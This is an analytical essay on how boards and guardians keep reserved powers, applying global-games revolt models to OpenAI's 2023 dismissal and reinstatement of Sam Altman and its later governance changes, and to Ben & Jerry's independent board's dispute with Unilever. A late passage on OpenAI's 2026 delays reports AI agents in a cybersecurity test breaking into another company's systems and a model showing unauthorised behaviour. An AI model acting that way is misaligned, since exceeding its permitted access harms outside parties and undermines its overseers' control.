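Suppose everyone knows that her strength is exactly 0.5. If all the employees expect a revolt, they all join and it succeeds. If none of them expects one, they all stay at work and she survives. Either outcome is consistent with what the employees expected, and the model gives no reason to think one is more likely than the other.

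Morris and Shin (2000) explain in *Global Games* that when people have slightly imperfect private information, often only one outcome is possible. Suppose c is 0.6 and each employee has a private estimate of the guardian's strength that may be up to 0.05 too high or too low, with all errors in that range equally likely. Employees will then join if their estimate is below 0.39, and a guardian with a strength below 0.40 will fall.

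- An employee whose estimate is exactly 0.39 thinks that the true figure lies somewhere between 0.34 and 0.44. Sixty per cent of that range is below 0.40, so he puts the chance of success at 0.6. This equals his cost, and he is indifferent. Anyone with a lower estimate joins, and anyone with a higher one stays.
- If the true strength is 0.40, employees' estimates are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.45. Forty per cent of them are below 0.39, so 40 per cent of the staff join, which is just enough. A weaker guardian faces more people and falls, while a stronger one faces fewer and survives.

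Near this point, a small difference in strength can determine whether a guardian keeps her staff. A guardian with a strength of 0.34 loses all of them, and one with a strength of 0.44 loses nobody.

The tipping point is 1 − c because the undecided employee cannot tell whether he is more or less pessimistic than his colleagues, so he treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. The chance that turnout is at least θ is then 1 − θ, and he is indifferent when this equals c. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) derives the same threshold for speculators attacking a currency. If employees also start with a shared opinion of the guardian, the tipping point approaches 1 − c as their private information becomes very precise. If that information is too vague compared with the shared opinion, more than one outcome may again be possible.

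Suppose a rival offers a job to everyone who leaves, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023, and this cuts c from 0.6 to 0.1. The strength needed to survive rises from 0.4 to 0.9. A guardian who could withstand losing half her staff would survive before the offer but not after it, although neither she nor her reasons have changed. The employees don't have to want the new jobs, since the offer makes it easy to threaten to leave.

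Because c is the cost of joining relative to the gain, a larger gain lowers c just as a smaller cost does. If joining costs an employee $60,000 and success is worth $100,000 to him, c is 0.6. If he owns shares that make success worth $600,000 to him, c is 0.1 even without a job offer. An employee also gives up less by signing a letter that threatens resignation than by resigning, at least until someone has to carry out the threat.

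### Loyalty, anger and reasons

Real employees sometimes join revolts even when the odds are poor. Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in which people punished bad behaviour even when doing so left them worse off, and other studies in which people were more likely to obey rules they believed treated them fairly.

The model can include some of this. Suppose 30 per cent of the staff are so angry that they would join whatever the odds. With c at 0.6, the tipping point rises from 0.40 to 0.58, because everyone else can count on their support. If 30 per cent are instead so loyal to the guardian or her cause that they would never join, it falls to 0.28. After the job offer, the same loyalty still lowers the tipping point, from 0.90 to 0.63.

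The model leaves out why people are loyal or angry. It treats a sound veto and a foolish one alike if the costs and the guardian's strength are the same. In practice, designers who have seen test results showing that a toy's magnets come loose may stay, while designers who know only that an outsider has overruled them may leave. A guardian who keeps her reasons confidential will find it harder to win over the first group and cannot answer the second.

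The model also limits the gain to people who join. But if a popular chief executive returns, every employee who wanted him back benefits, including those who took no risk. Purely selfish employees would therefore let others take the risk. The model fits best when those who take part get something others don't, such as the returning chief executive's trust or the good opinion of colleagues.

### Investors and partners

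Lenders face much the same choice as employees. Each can refuse to renew a loan, and the company runs out of money if too many do. The guardian's strength against lenders is the share of funding that the company can do without, and it may be above 1 if the company has enough cash to outlast the dispute. The cost c includes the interest or future profits that a lender gives up by leaving. A lender may leave even if he thinks the trustee was right to veto the toy, because he expects the others to leave and doesn't want to be the last one owed money.

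Partners that supply computing or distribution are usually fewer and larger, which can move the tipping point. Corsetti and colleagues add one large speculator to a model with many small ones. If the large speculator controls a share λ of the total pressure and is much better informed than the others, the tipping point rises from 1 − c to 1 − c + λc, because it adds its own pressure and makes the small speculators more willing to add theirs. If it is much less well informed, and λ is no greater than c, the tipping point does not move.

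A large player has far more influence if it moves first and in public. In the extreme case where it is vastly better informed than the small players, they ignore their own estimates and copy it, whatever its size. The table applies these results to a company whose well-informed partner controls 30 per cent of the pressure.

| Who can withdraw | Strength needed if c is 0.6 | Strength needed if c is 0.1 |
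|---|---|---|
| Many small players | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Small players and the partner, all deciding at once | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Small players, after the partner openly joins | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Small players, after the partner openly stays out | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| One supplier that controls everything | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

A sole supplier does not need to coordinate with anyone, so if its information is good, it can defeat almost any guardian who could not survive without that supplier. Depending on one computing provider is therefore more dangerous to a guardian than depending on ten equally important ones, even if the company buys the same amount of computing in total.

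These figures assume that the partner wants the guardian to lose. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large investor who already holds assets in the threatened currency may prefer no attack, and that its presence then makes one less likely. It may still join if it thinks an attack is likely enough. Similarly, a partner with a large stake in the toy maker could try to calm the staff when a dispute begins, then start hiring them the next day.

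### What surviving a revolt changes

In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) model people who can attack repeatedly while learning more about their target's strength. The first attack works as it does in the single contest. If the guardian survives it, everyone learns that she is stronger than the tipping point, and everyone knows that the others have learned this too.

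This changes the next contest even if her strength stays the same. An employee who thought she was about to fall anyway might have joined the first revolt without expecting any support. After she survives, nobody has reason to join another revolt unless others do. Calm can then last, because employees who expect no revolt will not start one.

A guardian with a strength of 0.5 falls if she has never faced a test and c is 0.1. But if she has already survived a revolt when c was 0.6, everyone knows that her strength is above 0.4. If a job offer then cuts c to 0.1, a successful revolt is possible but not inevitable.

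How much protection a guardian gains from surviving a revolt depends on how tempting the revolt was. With precise information, surviving when c is 0.6 shows only that her strength is above 0.4, while surviving when c is 0.1 shows that it is above 0.9. Winning her first contest when nobody else is hiring shows little about her strength, because staff then have less reason to revolt.

Angeletos and colleagues show that new private information or a loss of strength can also end the calm by making another attack possible, and that a large enough loss of strength can make one unavoidable. News about the size of the last attack can make another possible almost at once. If 38 per cent of the staff walked out and the guardian could have withstood losing just under 40 per cent, the organisers have good reason to try again. The guardian could raise the cost of joining, for example with bonuses that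 employees forfeit if they leave. But Angeletos and colleagues suggest that such defences may become more expensive as attackers learn more, and may only postpone the crisis.

Their game ends when the defender falls, so it does not cover what happens after a defeat. The same reasoning can apply in reverse, though, if a defeated guardian keeps her post and her strength does not change. Everyone now knows that a revolt by 40 per cent of the staff would be enough to defeat her. An employee who once thought her unbeatable, and would have stayed at work whatever his colleagues did, should now join a revolt if he expects them to. This adds to any damage the defeat does to beliefs about her firmness, and an incident alone may set off a second revolt.

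### Replacing a leader and withholding a signature

A guardian who replaces a leader needs many people to do something new, while one who withholds a signature or a release approval can simply not act, leaving her opponents to find people who will. If the whole staff stayed home the next day, a new chief executive would have no company to run, but a refusal to sign a toy's release would still hold because the toy would stay in the warehouse.

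Withholding a signature therefore shifts the coordination problem to the managers. To sell the toy without the trustee's signature, they need warehouse workers, lawyers and shops to take part in a sale that the charter forbids, and each of them may worry about being liable later. Dragu and Polborn show that a ruler may choose a lawful policy over an unlawful one he prefers, because officials would carry out the unlawful one half-heartedly. They also argue that widely known laws can help each official expect the others to be reluctant. Both effects help the guardian here.

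The trustee can still face a revolt when she blocks a toy. Designers can resign over that as easily as over a dismissed chief executive, and lenders can leave for either reason. But a revolt against a veto achieves less by itself. If the staff refuse to work for a new chief executive, the appointment has already failed, whereas if they resign over a veto, the toy remains unsold until the trustee gives in or someone removes or bypasses her.

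Some powers that seem to require only withholding approval also need other people's cooperation. If the shops will not accept a toy without the trustee's signature, she can block it alone. But if any designer can send the files to a factory, she depends on the designers to obey her refusal. Similarly, a committee with the right to halt the release of an AI model depends on engineers to obey it if they can release the model without its approval.

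Delay also affects the two powers differently. If a bidder for the toy maker will wait only two months, the trustee can block the sale by refusing to sign for that long. But if she has dismissed the chief executive and the staff reject his successor, each week of delay gives employees more time to find other jobs and shops more time to find other suppliers.

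## OpenAI: the board that dismissed its chief executive and was reversed

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity whose directors choose their own successors. Donations did not cover the cost of its plans, so in 2019 the board moved the staff and the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary, which took $1 billion from Microsoft. As Fried and Reiter describe it, the charity's directors had full control of this subsidiary, including its money and staff. Their duty was to the mission of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) that is safe and benefits all of humanity. They apparently had no duty to make a profit for anyone. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board.

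OpenAI warned each investor that they might lose everything, that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit. It also said it was hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence existed. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to sue, but they can still press the board to reverse a decision.

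The directors had the formal authority to take much smaller steps than dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, such as delaying a product. But they had come to doubt what he was telling them, and because he was their main source of information, they could not easily have checked whether he had carried out a smaller order. Dismissal therefore probably seemed the only power worth using.

### Five days in November 2023

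On the morning of Friday 17 November, the board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board, ran the business. Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the outsiders made up a majority. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, they told Altman that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director.

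In a short public explanation, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board expected "a seamless transition". The same announcement removed Brockman as chair but kept him in his job at the company. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures that day, including the director of research. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, declared its confidence in OpenAI and Murati.

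**Saturday 18 November.** Microsoft, other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers privately pressed the board to take Altman back. At some point in the dispute, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This position was legally defensible, and OpenAI had told investors much the same thing in its notice to them, but it gave 770 employees no reason to stay.

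On Sunday 19 November, the board refused to reinstate Altman. It replaced Murati, who had been working for his return, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team, and that colleagues could come with them.

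On Monday 20 November, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

**Tuesday 21 November.** While the two sides negotiated, Microsoft's chief technology officer promised in public to match the pay of anyone who came.

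On Wednesday 22 November, the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The departing directors won some concessions. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and he accepted an outside investigation into the events. But the board's use of its power still failed, because he got his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had to leave as part of the settlement.

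### What turned the outcome

By Sunday, investors, executives and Microsoft had all pressed the board, which responded by appointing a second interim chief executive. It gave in only after the staff letter. The other three directors still had a majority of the four-person board without Sutskever, so his change of side did not force the reversal. His signature probably mattered more because it showed colleagues that even one of the people behind the dismissal thought it was a mistake.

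The letter in turn depended on Microsoft's offer, which made signing much less risky. 91 per cent of the staff signed, much as the revolt model would predict. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much of the same work.

Microsoft's offer also undermined the directors' one remaining threat, which was to let the company collapse for the sake of the mission. A board willing to do that is hard to intimidate as long as collapse would stop the work. After Sunday night, collapse would not have stopped it, because Altman and most of the researchers would have continued at Microsoft, where the charity's directors had no authority. The directors now had to choose between Altman under some nonprofit board and Altman under none, and by their own standards the first was better. So the board reversed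 itself largely because its opponents had found a way to continue the work outside its control.

The staff also had a financial reason to sign. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports during the crisis suggested that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. It went ahead a few months later. How much this mattered is disputed. Some employees were loyal to Altman, some wanted to sell their shares, some feared for the company, and some may have signed because everyone around them was. All of these were reasons to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much each one mattered.

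It is also unclear whether 700 people would have left, since Microsoft would have had to absorb a whole company's staff within weeks. The directors might have refused to back down, on the assumption that the staff would not follow through. But they would have been risking the company on that assumption after three days of misjudging almost everyone's reactions.

### Was it about safety?

Fried and Reiter conclude that worries about safety were apparently at least part of the reason for the dismissal. They rely mainly on press reports that some directors thought Altman was commercialising products too fast and too secretively. The same reports describe a quarrel between Altman and Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its competitor Anthropic. But Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply not have liked Altman.

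As part of the settlement, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

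There is reason for some caution about the review, because the full report remains private and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the settlement. But Shear, whom the old board had chosen, had already written in November 2023 that he had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying". In a podcast interview the same week, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

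These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that meets occasionally and relies on the chief executive for its information cannot oversee safety if he misleads it, even when no particular product worries anyone. On this view, candour was a safety issue at OpenAI, as it would not be at a company whose products pose little danger. I find this a persuasive reason to want a different chief executive but a much weaker reason for emergency action, because employees cannot check a general claim that trust has been lost. The directors could not point to a dangerous model or a test result, and they gave almost no details in public.

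Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI, and some of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, or to feel strongly either way. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. The jury found against Musk on 18 May, but its verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

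Sutskever's remark about the employees matches WilmerHale's finding that the board had not expected its actions to destabilise the company. The directors who removed Altman had prepared their case for months but seem to have given little thought to whose support they would need. Their failure was therefore partly one of judgement, whatever the merits of their complaint. They were also in a weak position, and it is hard to say whether a better-prepared board would have won. Showing Murati's evidence and Sutskever's memo to senior staff beforehand might have kept some of their support, but it might equally have given Altman a week's warning.

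Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal also damaged the mission it was meant to serve, since Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to found competing companies. Altman did stay, but it is less certain that the dismissal caused the other two to leave, because both remained for months after the crisis and people leave successful AI companies for many reasons, including the chance to run one.

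### How the power nearly disappeared, and what replaced it

The board kept all its legal rights after the settlement. It came closest to losing them a year later, for financial reasons. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to make the charity a large shareholder of the business without control over it. The plan would also have removed the cap on investors' profits, because SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made the cap's removal a condition of new funding. If the plan had gone through, the 2023 board's successors would have had no power to dismiss anyone at the company.

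OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and the attorney general of each state supervises such charities on the public's behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries under Delaware law, which in this case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, and she and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change its plans. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

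The final structure dates from 28 October 2025. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and others. On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

| Power | Who holds it | Main outside check or limit |
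|---|---|---|
| Appoint all of the company's directors | The Foundation's board | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give this up |
| Block a sale of the company or a change of its mission | The Foundation's board | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission |
| Halt the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes to its authority or to governance |
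| Remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year | Two-thirds of the votes held by other shareholders | The Foundation chooses the replacements |

The power to halt releases is the most important addition here. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company board's meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. If a misinformed board was the problem in 2023, this access is a sensible remedy, though it still depends on managers telling the company's board the truth.

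The Foundation's independence from the company is a weaker point. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and only Kolter did not. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. California also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training reminding them that their duty is to the mission.

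The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out enforcement in more detail. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. He may hire experts to study major transactions and charge the Foundation for their reasonable cost. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

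One notable gap is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the special class of shares that carries the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice, but not permission. An attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

### Has anyone used the new power?

OpenAI held back several projects on safety grounds in 2026, which looks at first like the committee's doing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of its most advanced training after AI agents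 in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into another company's systems. Some larger training runs stayed on hold longer. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Within the month, OpenAI also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

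Neither OpenAI's account nor the Associated Press attributes any of these decisions to the Safety and Security Committee. Management announced them as its own. The committee may have insisted on some of them in private, or managers may have expected it to insist and acted first. Managers may also have wanted to slow down anyway. Other AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, and OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before industry leaders were due to meet President Trump. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, which is the usual difficulty in judging whether a power works as a deterrent. The committee is not known to have blocked any release that management wanted.

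The activist Robert Weissman goes further. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was surely an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's conclusion more than it refutes it. Altman draws the opposite lesson from the 2026 delays. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he defended the "incredibly complicated structure", saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously good for its shareholders. Altman is not a neutral witness, and his agreement with the restriction does not show that it would hold against a chief executive who opposed it.

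A share listing could put more strain on the arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given what was happening in safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the listing in the first half of 2027. It also reports that weak investor interest led OpenAI to cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have asked yet.

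Listing would also let smaller shareholders sue. At present a shareholder needs at least 2 per cent of the company to sue its directors for balancing their duties wrongly, a stake worth $25 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking. For listed companies, Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million of shares if that is less. Such lawsuits would be hard to win, especially over safety, where the charter forbids directors to consider profit. But even a weak lawsuit takes time to defend, and whoever holds the veto may use it less often if they expect a lawsuit each time.

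### Are today's directors any stronger?

Fried and Reiter argue that little has changed. Investors could not effectively remove or sue the directors in 2023 and can hardly do so now, so they still face the risk that the directors will ruin them. The duties of a public benefit corporation's directors do not help investors much. When directors weigh investors' interests against other interests, their decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and at least one sensible person would approve of it. Fried told Gioino that today's directors are "not really constrained" any more than their predecessors were.

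This seems right as a description of investors' legal position. But the 2023 board had broad legal freedom to act, and its decision was still reversed. Freedom from investors helps a reserved power hold, but what happens when staff and partners resist matters more.

The case for outside enforcement is only partly convincing. In 2025, the attorneys general stopped the charity from handing over control after its board had announced that it would. This is the best evidence that someone outside a company can preserve a board's power even when the board is ready to give it up. The agreement also makes it riskier for managers to bypass the committee. If they released a model that the committee had halted, they would breach a contract with the Foundation and invite two state governments to intervene, and the company's directors could not defend themselves by pointing to the profits. Lawyers and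 compliance staff would have good reason to refuse to help.

The attorneys general could do little about another staff revolt. Both already had authority over the charity in November 2023, and the crisis took five days, less than a quarter of California's notice period. No official can order engineers to stay or forbid a competitor to hire them. Fried and Reiter expect the present directors to avoid a fight for this reason, and because rivals have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would do less good. They also doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will or the political weight to enforce the conditions.

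The Foundation's wealth also gives its directors a reason not to order a halt. It owned 26 per cent of the company when the new structure began. If it still held that much at a value of $1.25 trillion, a halt that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation more than $3 billion that it could have given to causes its directors care about. In 2023, the outside directors held no shares, and the charity was supposed to receive only the profits above the investors' cap.

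I still think the new power is stronger than the old one, mainly because halting a model requires less cooperation from other people than installing a new chief executive. But I am judging by the power's design, since no majority of staff has yet threatened to leave over a delayed release.

### What OpenAI lost

The legal right survived only because officials outside the company defended it. In some respects it is now better, because the power over releases is written down where employees can read it, and a court can enforce the agreement.

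Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board immediately after the reversal. The fourth, D'Angelo, still sat on the Foundation's board after the restructuring, so Gioino overstates the change in writing that Altman himself selected the current board. Fried and Reiter are more careful, presuming that the new directors were chosen partly because people expected them to behave differently. If employees and managers believe this too, replacing the directors will not have restored much of the board's reputation for firmness.

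The reversal probably did the most damage to the belief that the board can remove Altman against his will. Everyone at OpenAI knows that nine-tenths of the staff backed him within three days, and any future director will expect them to do so again unless they have visibly turned against him. The implications for safety decisions are much less clear. The employees who signed the letter were rejecting an unexplained change of leader, and many of them might accept a halt if the committee could show them that a model was dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. A committee that acted on such concerns against management's wishes could start with allies among the staff, which the 2023 board never had.

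## Ben & Jerry's: the independent board that tried to stop sales in Israeli settlements

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who withdrew their decision within five days, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's never withdrew theirs. They went to court to defend it and lost. Some of them stayed in office for more than three years afterwards, so their case shows how an owner treats an independent board after its veto has failed.

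### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote political causes as well as sell ice cream. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and buyers became interested. Unilever outbid a group led by Cohen, offering $43.60 a share against the group's $38. As van den Hoek (2025) explains in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, the directors insisted that any buyer recognise the social mission and set up an independent board to protect it.

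The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove a fellow independent director. Unilever became the sole shareholder but promised to elect whoever the independent directors nominated.

The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the essential integrity of the brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in any way that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept responsibility for finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not assign to the board. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive controlled the staff. The board could therefore forbid some things, but it had no employees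 to carry out its decisions.

The two sets of powers overlapped, because a decision about where to sell ice cream concerns both the brand and operations. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement gave no guidance for resolving such conflicts. For two decades the overlap caused little visible harm and no open conflict, although the directors considered suing Unilever at times. During that period the company campaigned for same-sex marriage and action on climate change, and Unilever dropped its plan to close the Waterbury plant.

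### The licence

The businessman Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including in the West Bank. Campaigners began to press the board about this around 2014. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements, and that October the company and Zinger removed the territories from his licence, but he kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location.

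The licence was due to expire at the end of 2022, and Zinger could not renew it without Ben & Jerry's consent. The board could therefore act by withholding consent, which usually requires less cooperation than replacing a chief executive. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence.

The announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes. The board, led by its chair, Anuradha Mittal, had to send its own statement to NBC News saying it disagreed.

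Unilever first said it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. But more than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued in the United States, consumers brought two class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority concluded that the decision appeared to violate the conditions on which it had approved the 2000 purchase. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

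By then Unilever had bypassed the directors. In June 2022 it settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories himself, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He did not get the English trademarks, but he no longer needed a licence, so the board's refusal to renew it still stood but could not stop his sales. The toy maker's managers used a similar workaround when they licensed a forbidden design to a sister company.

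### The first lawsuit

The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two representatives against, and filed its complaint on 5 July 2022, after the transfer had closed. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would protect its position until a trial. The merger agreement seemed to support the request, since it stated that breaches would cause "irreparable damages" and that Ben & Jerry's could obtain an injunction. But on 22 August the court refused because it found the alleged harm too speculative.

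The refusal did not decide whether Unilever had broken the agreement. In September the board added complaints that Unilever had stopped paying the independent directors and had threatened to limit their authority if the lawsuit continued. The two sides settled in December, before the court ruled on whether Unilever had broken the agreement.

Under the settlement, Unilever agreed to acknowledge the board's responsibility for the mission and the brand. It also agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal chose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The directors won something for causes they supported, but they failed to stop the sales because Zinger kept the business.

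### From the settlement to an empty board

The settlement soon caused new disputes. In 2023 Mittal chose two organisations that supported the boycott movement against Israel, and Unilever refused consent. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. When Unilever rejected her next two choices, the board sued again. Its complaint, filed in November 2024, also accused Unilever of blocking four attempts to speak publicly about the conflict and of threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members. Unilever denied the claims.

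In March 2025 the board alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, without the required consultation and because he supported the social mission. Stever had joined Ben & Jerry's in 1988. Unilever replied that it had tried several times to discuss his position with the board, and it has since said that he resigned voluntarily. Forbes reported that employees walked out in protest, but a Unilever veteran, Jochanan Senf, became chief executive that year.

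In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying its trustees had resisted "basic oversight". Greenfield resigned in protest that September, 47 years after he helped found the company.

Unilever then separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's owner in December 2025. Magnum had no right to dismiss the independent directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. A retroactive nine-year limit on service disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

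The former directors challenged the new rules in the lawsuit they had begun in 2024. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over appointing and removing directors. The directors may still contest the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed.

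Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes the directors as having experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. Their backgrounds suit the role, but the old independent directors did not choose them. Cohen calls the appointments improper. A company spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (2026), for *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the new directors give the company the governance the merger agreement requires.

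Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal in September. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses her of abusive conduct and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and she is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. No court has yet decided who is right. The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, which Magnum calls a mischaracterisation.

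Ben & Jerry's still campaigns, but managers who answer to its owner now decide how far it goes. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) mentions Senf's public commentary on democracy and the American midterm elections, as well as refugee support in Britain. Sales grew by 9 per cent in the first nine months of the year. Cohen complains that Magnum stops the brand from criticising President Trump, and both founders want the brand separated from Magnum.

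### Did the first defeat invite the later ones?

The order of events suggests that it did. In 2008 Unilever kept a plant open after the board objected. After 2022 it treated the board more and more harshly, from vetoing donations to cutting off the foundation, and Magnum then emptied the board. Both companies had also learned from the first lawsuit that an owner could act before a dispute was settled, because a court would not necessarily stop it in the meantime. A settlement might cost a few million dollars, a small sum for Unilever, which was worth about $150 billion.

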